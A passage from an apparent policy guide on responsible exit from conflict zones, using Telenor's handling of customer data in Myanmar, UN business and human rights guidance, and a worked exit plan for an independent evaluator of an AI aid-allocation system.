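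In December 2025 the contact point decided that Telenor hadn't done enough to assess and reduce the risks to people in Myanmar. It accepted that the threats to employees were serious, but found that Telenor was wrong to put their safety first whatever the danger to customers. It also found that Telenor should have reassessed the whole sale when the local owner became a condition, and that the contract should have required M1 to adopt specific human rights policies. However, the contact point hadn't seen Telenor's confidential security assessments, so Telenor may have had better reasons than it could show.

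Telenor had no exit plan before the coup. Telenor said in a later review that it was unclear how much difference one would have made, but the contact point was confident that a plan would have helped. With one, Telenor could have looked for ways to store less data, warned customers about the records it held, prepared evacuations and worked with other companies to resist the army. The contact point is probably right, at least about warnings and evacuations. But a plan wouldn't have made the army less violent, and the law limited how much data Telenor could avoid keeping.

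In April 2026 a Swedish nonprofit sued Telenor on behalf of customers whose data it had shared. According to SOMO's *Telenor’s role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar*, the lawsuit covers at least 1,253 phone numbers. It alleges that one belonged to Zeya Thaw, an opponent of the army, whom soldiers arrested shortly after Telenor's subsidiary handed over his records. The army later executed him. In a reply quoted in Myanmar Now's *Myanmar clients sue Norway's Telenor for giving data to junta*, Telenor said it "could not play Russian roulette with the lives of our employees". On 17 September a Norwegian court allowed the case to go ahead as a class action, and Telenor appealed in October. No court has yet decided whether the company is liable.

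Telenor shared those records while it was still in Myanmar, so the harm described in the lawsuit came from staying. Leaving created a separate danger, because a company close to the army acquired all the remaining records. *Staying or Leaving Myanmar Part 2*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, warns more generally that conditions may worsen if less scrupulous companies replace those that leave. It is hard to say how much worse the sale made things for Telenor's customers, since the army would have put pressure on any owner, but an owner with ties to the army had less reason to resist.

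Telenor also kept to its red line without preventing the harm that the line was meant to stop. It never switched on the listening equipment, but it sold it ready for use. A study that Telenor paid for during the mediation advised people to assume that such equipment was probably active on all four mobile networks by 2024. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake if it refused to run a system for the police but left them a working copy. Its red line should cover what happens to its work after it leaves.

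The damage has proved difficult to repair. The complainants asked Telenor to put $180 million, or $10 for each former customer, into a fund for digital security. Telenor thought the fund should only teach people about digital risks, and mediation ended in 2024 without a full agreement. While it still has a budget for the country, an organisation that may have to leave in a hurry should set aside money for the people it could harm.

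### The UN's advice on leaving

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) address this problem, though their authors wrote them for businesses and they create no new legal obligations. Under Principle 19, a company that causes harm should stop. A company that contributes to harm should stop contributing and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains. If its only connection is through a partner that does the harm, it should take these steps:

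1. Use any leverage it has to prevent or reduce the harm.
2. If it has too little, try to get more, for example by offering training or other incentives, or by working with others.
3. If that fails, consider ending the relationship, taking into account credible assessments of the harm that ending it could do.

Some companies stay because they can't replace an essential partner. The worse the abuse, the sooner such a company needs to see improvement. While it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing to reduce the harm, and it should accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences.

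At the third step, Principle 19 only requires a company to "consider" leaving. It can be hard to tell whether a company is contributing to harm or merely connected to it. The contact point thought that giving customer records to the army could count as contributing, but it didn't think it had to decide which category applied to Telenor.

*Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence for Business in Conflict-Affected Contexts* (2022), from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), gives more specific guidance for wars. It is mainly for businesses, though its publisher also mentions "other actors". It covers a company's effects on the conflict as well as on people. For example, an aid system could be accurate for everyone on its list and still make a war worse if the list left out families in rebel areas.

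The UN human rights office, OHCHR, advises companies to plan their exit when they begin work. Its *Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts* (2023) suggests agreeing action plans with service providers and arranging compensation for employees in advance. A nonprofit can use this advice, but it should be stricter about the exception that lets companies stay with essential partners. A company may need a supplier to survive, but an evaluator that exists to protect the public shouldn't stay just because it needs the contract.

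### A worked exit plan

Suppose an independent evaluator is advising the social affairs ministry of a country at war. The ministry wants to use AI to decide which households get cash aid, and about 400,000 qualify. This would be a Tier 3 use under SAFE AI. Before starting, the evaluator writes the following plan and puts the parts that need the ministry's cooperation into its contract with the ministry.

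| Subject | What the evaluator decides in advance |
|---|---|
| Red lines | The ministry won't share household data with the police, army or security service, even one record at a time. A person will hear every appeal. |
| Reviews | Every three months, and within a week of a coup, a threat to staff or a new request for data. |
| Who decides | A committee of three people outside the country, including one who doesn't work for the evaluator. Local staff advise it but can't approve requests. |
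| Publication | The red lines, test methods and error rates at the start. If the evaluator leaves, its reasons, once staff are safe. |
| Data | Tests use records without names, addresses or phone numbers. The evaluator keeps them abroad and deletes them after 30 days, after checking that this is legal. |
| Local staff | Six months' pay and relocation money for each person, held abroad. Nobody's name appears in a report without their consent. |
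| Aid recipients | The ministry tells them who can see their data. A local charity takes complaints and removes names before passing them on. |

Local staff are safer if they can truthfully say they have no power to agree to a request. Routine deletion matters because deleting data after the authorities have asked for it can be dangerous, as Telenor found.

Seven months later, the ministry asks to give the security service the names and addresses of everyone on the list, because it thinks rebels are claiming aid. The local manager replies that only the committee can answer, and tells the committee the same day. The committee suspends the evaluator's work on the system and tries to find out who wants the data. It learns that the interior minister prompted the request and that the social affairs minister would welcome a reason to refuse.

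The committee first offers to help the ministry check for false claims itself, so that no names have to leave the building. It then asks the foreign donor that funds most of the aid to support its refusal, and gives the ministry 14 days to drop the request. The government suggests a compromise in which the security service would ask about one household at a time. The committee rejects this because the red line rules out individual requests too, and Telenor's records also reached the army through such requests.

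On the fourteenth day the government orders the ministry to share the whole list. The committee estimates that if the evaluator left and testing stopped, the system would wrongly reject 6% of eligible households instead of 4%. That is 8,000 more households without aid, and they would suffer almost at once, like the patients of an MSF clinic that closes. The committee still decides to leave, because the evaluator would otherwise be improving a list that the security service uses to find people, and its name would reassure donors.

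The evaluator tries to reduce the harm to those 8,000 households. It gives the ministry and the donor a record of the system's known errors and a simple appeals procedure that clerks can run on paper. It also asks the donor to pay an aid agency to help people who wrongly lose their money. None of this requires access to the list.

The evaluator pays its local staff and helps two of them move abroad before it announces anything. It warns the charity that takes complaints, which can then decide whether to close its phone line. It deletes its last test records on the usual date, since rushing might look like defiance and put staff at risk. Trusted aid workers tell families that the security service can now see the list, so that the families can decide whether it is safe to stay at the address they gave.

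Three weeks later the evaluator publishes a short statement saying it left because the government wouldn't keep household data from the security service. If local staff had thought publishing too dangerous, it would have told the donor and other evaluators privately and waited.

The plan has kept the evaluator from making the list more useful to the security service, but the government still has the names. The evaluator could best have protected the people listed before it signed the contract, when the ministry still wanted its help. It could have insisted that the ministry delete unneeded details and let the aid agency hold the names and addresses separately. If the ministry had refused, the evaluator should have turned down the work.
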